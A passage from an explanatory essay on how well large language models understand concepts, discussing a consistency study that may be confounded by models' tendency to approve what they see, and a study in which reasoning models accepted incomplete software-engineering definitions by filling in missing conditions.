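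With only ten models, that association could easily depend on one or two of them, and it disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within the same model. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would also look consistent on many of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say they haven't fully separated that tendency from consistency. Regardless of these statistics, a model can apply a wrong idea consistently, as can a pupil who believes every haiku has eight syllables in its second line.

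Some apparent failures of understanding may even occur because a model fills in information that the text leaves out. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two models that reason at length accepted a falsified definition, while at least one model without such reasoning rejected it. One definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted that the primary component must be the one that fails. GPT-5.2 supplied this condition in its reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct, much as people overlook missing words when they proofread their own writing. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, so in Firestone's terms the mistake was one of performance.
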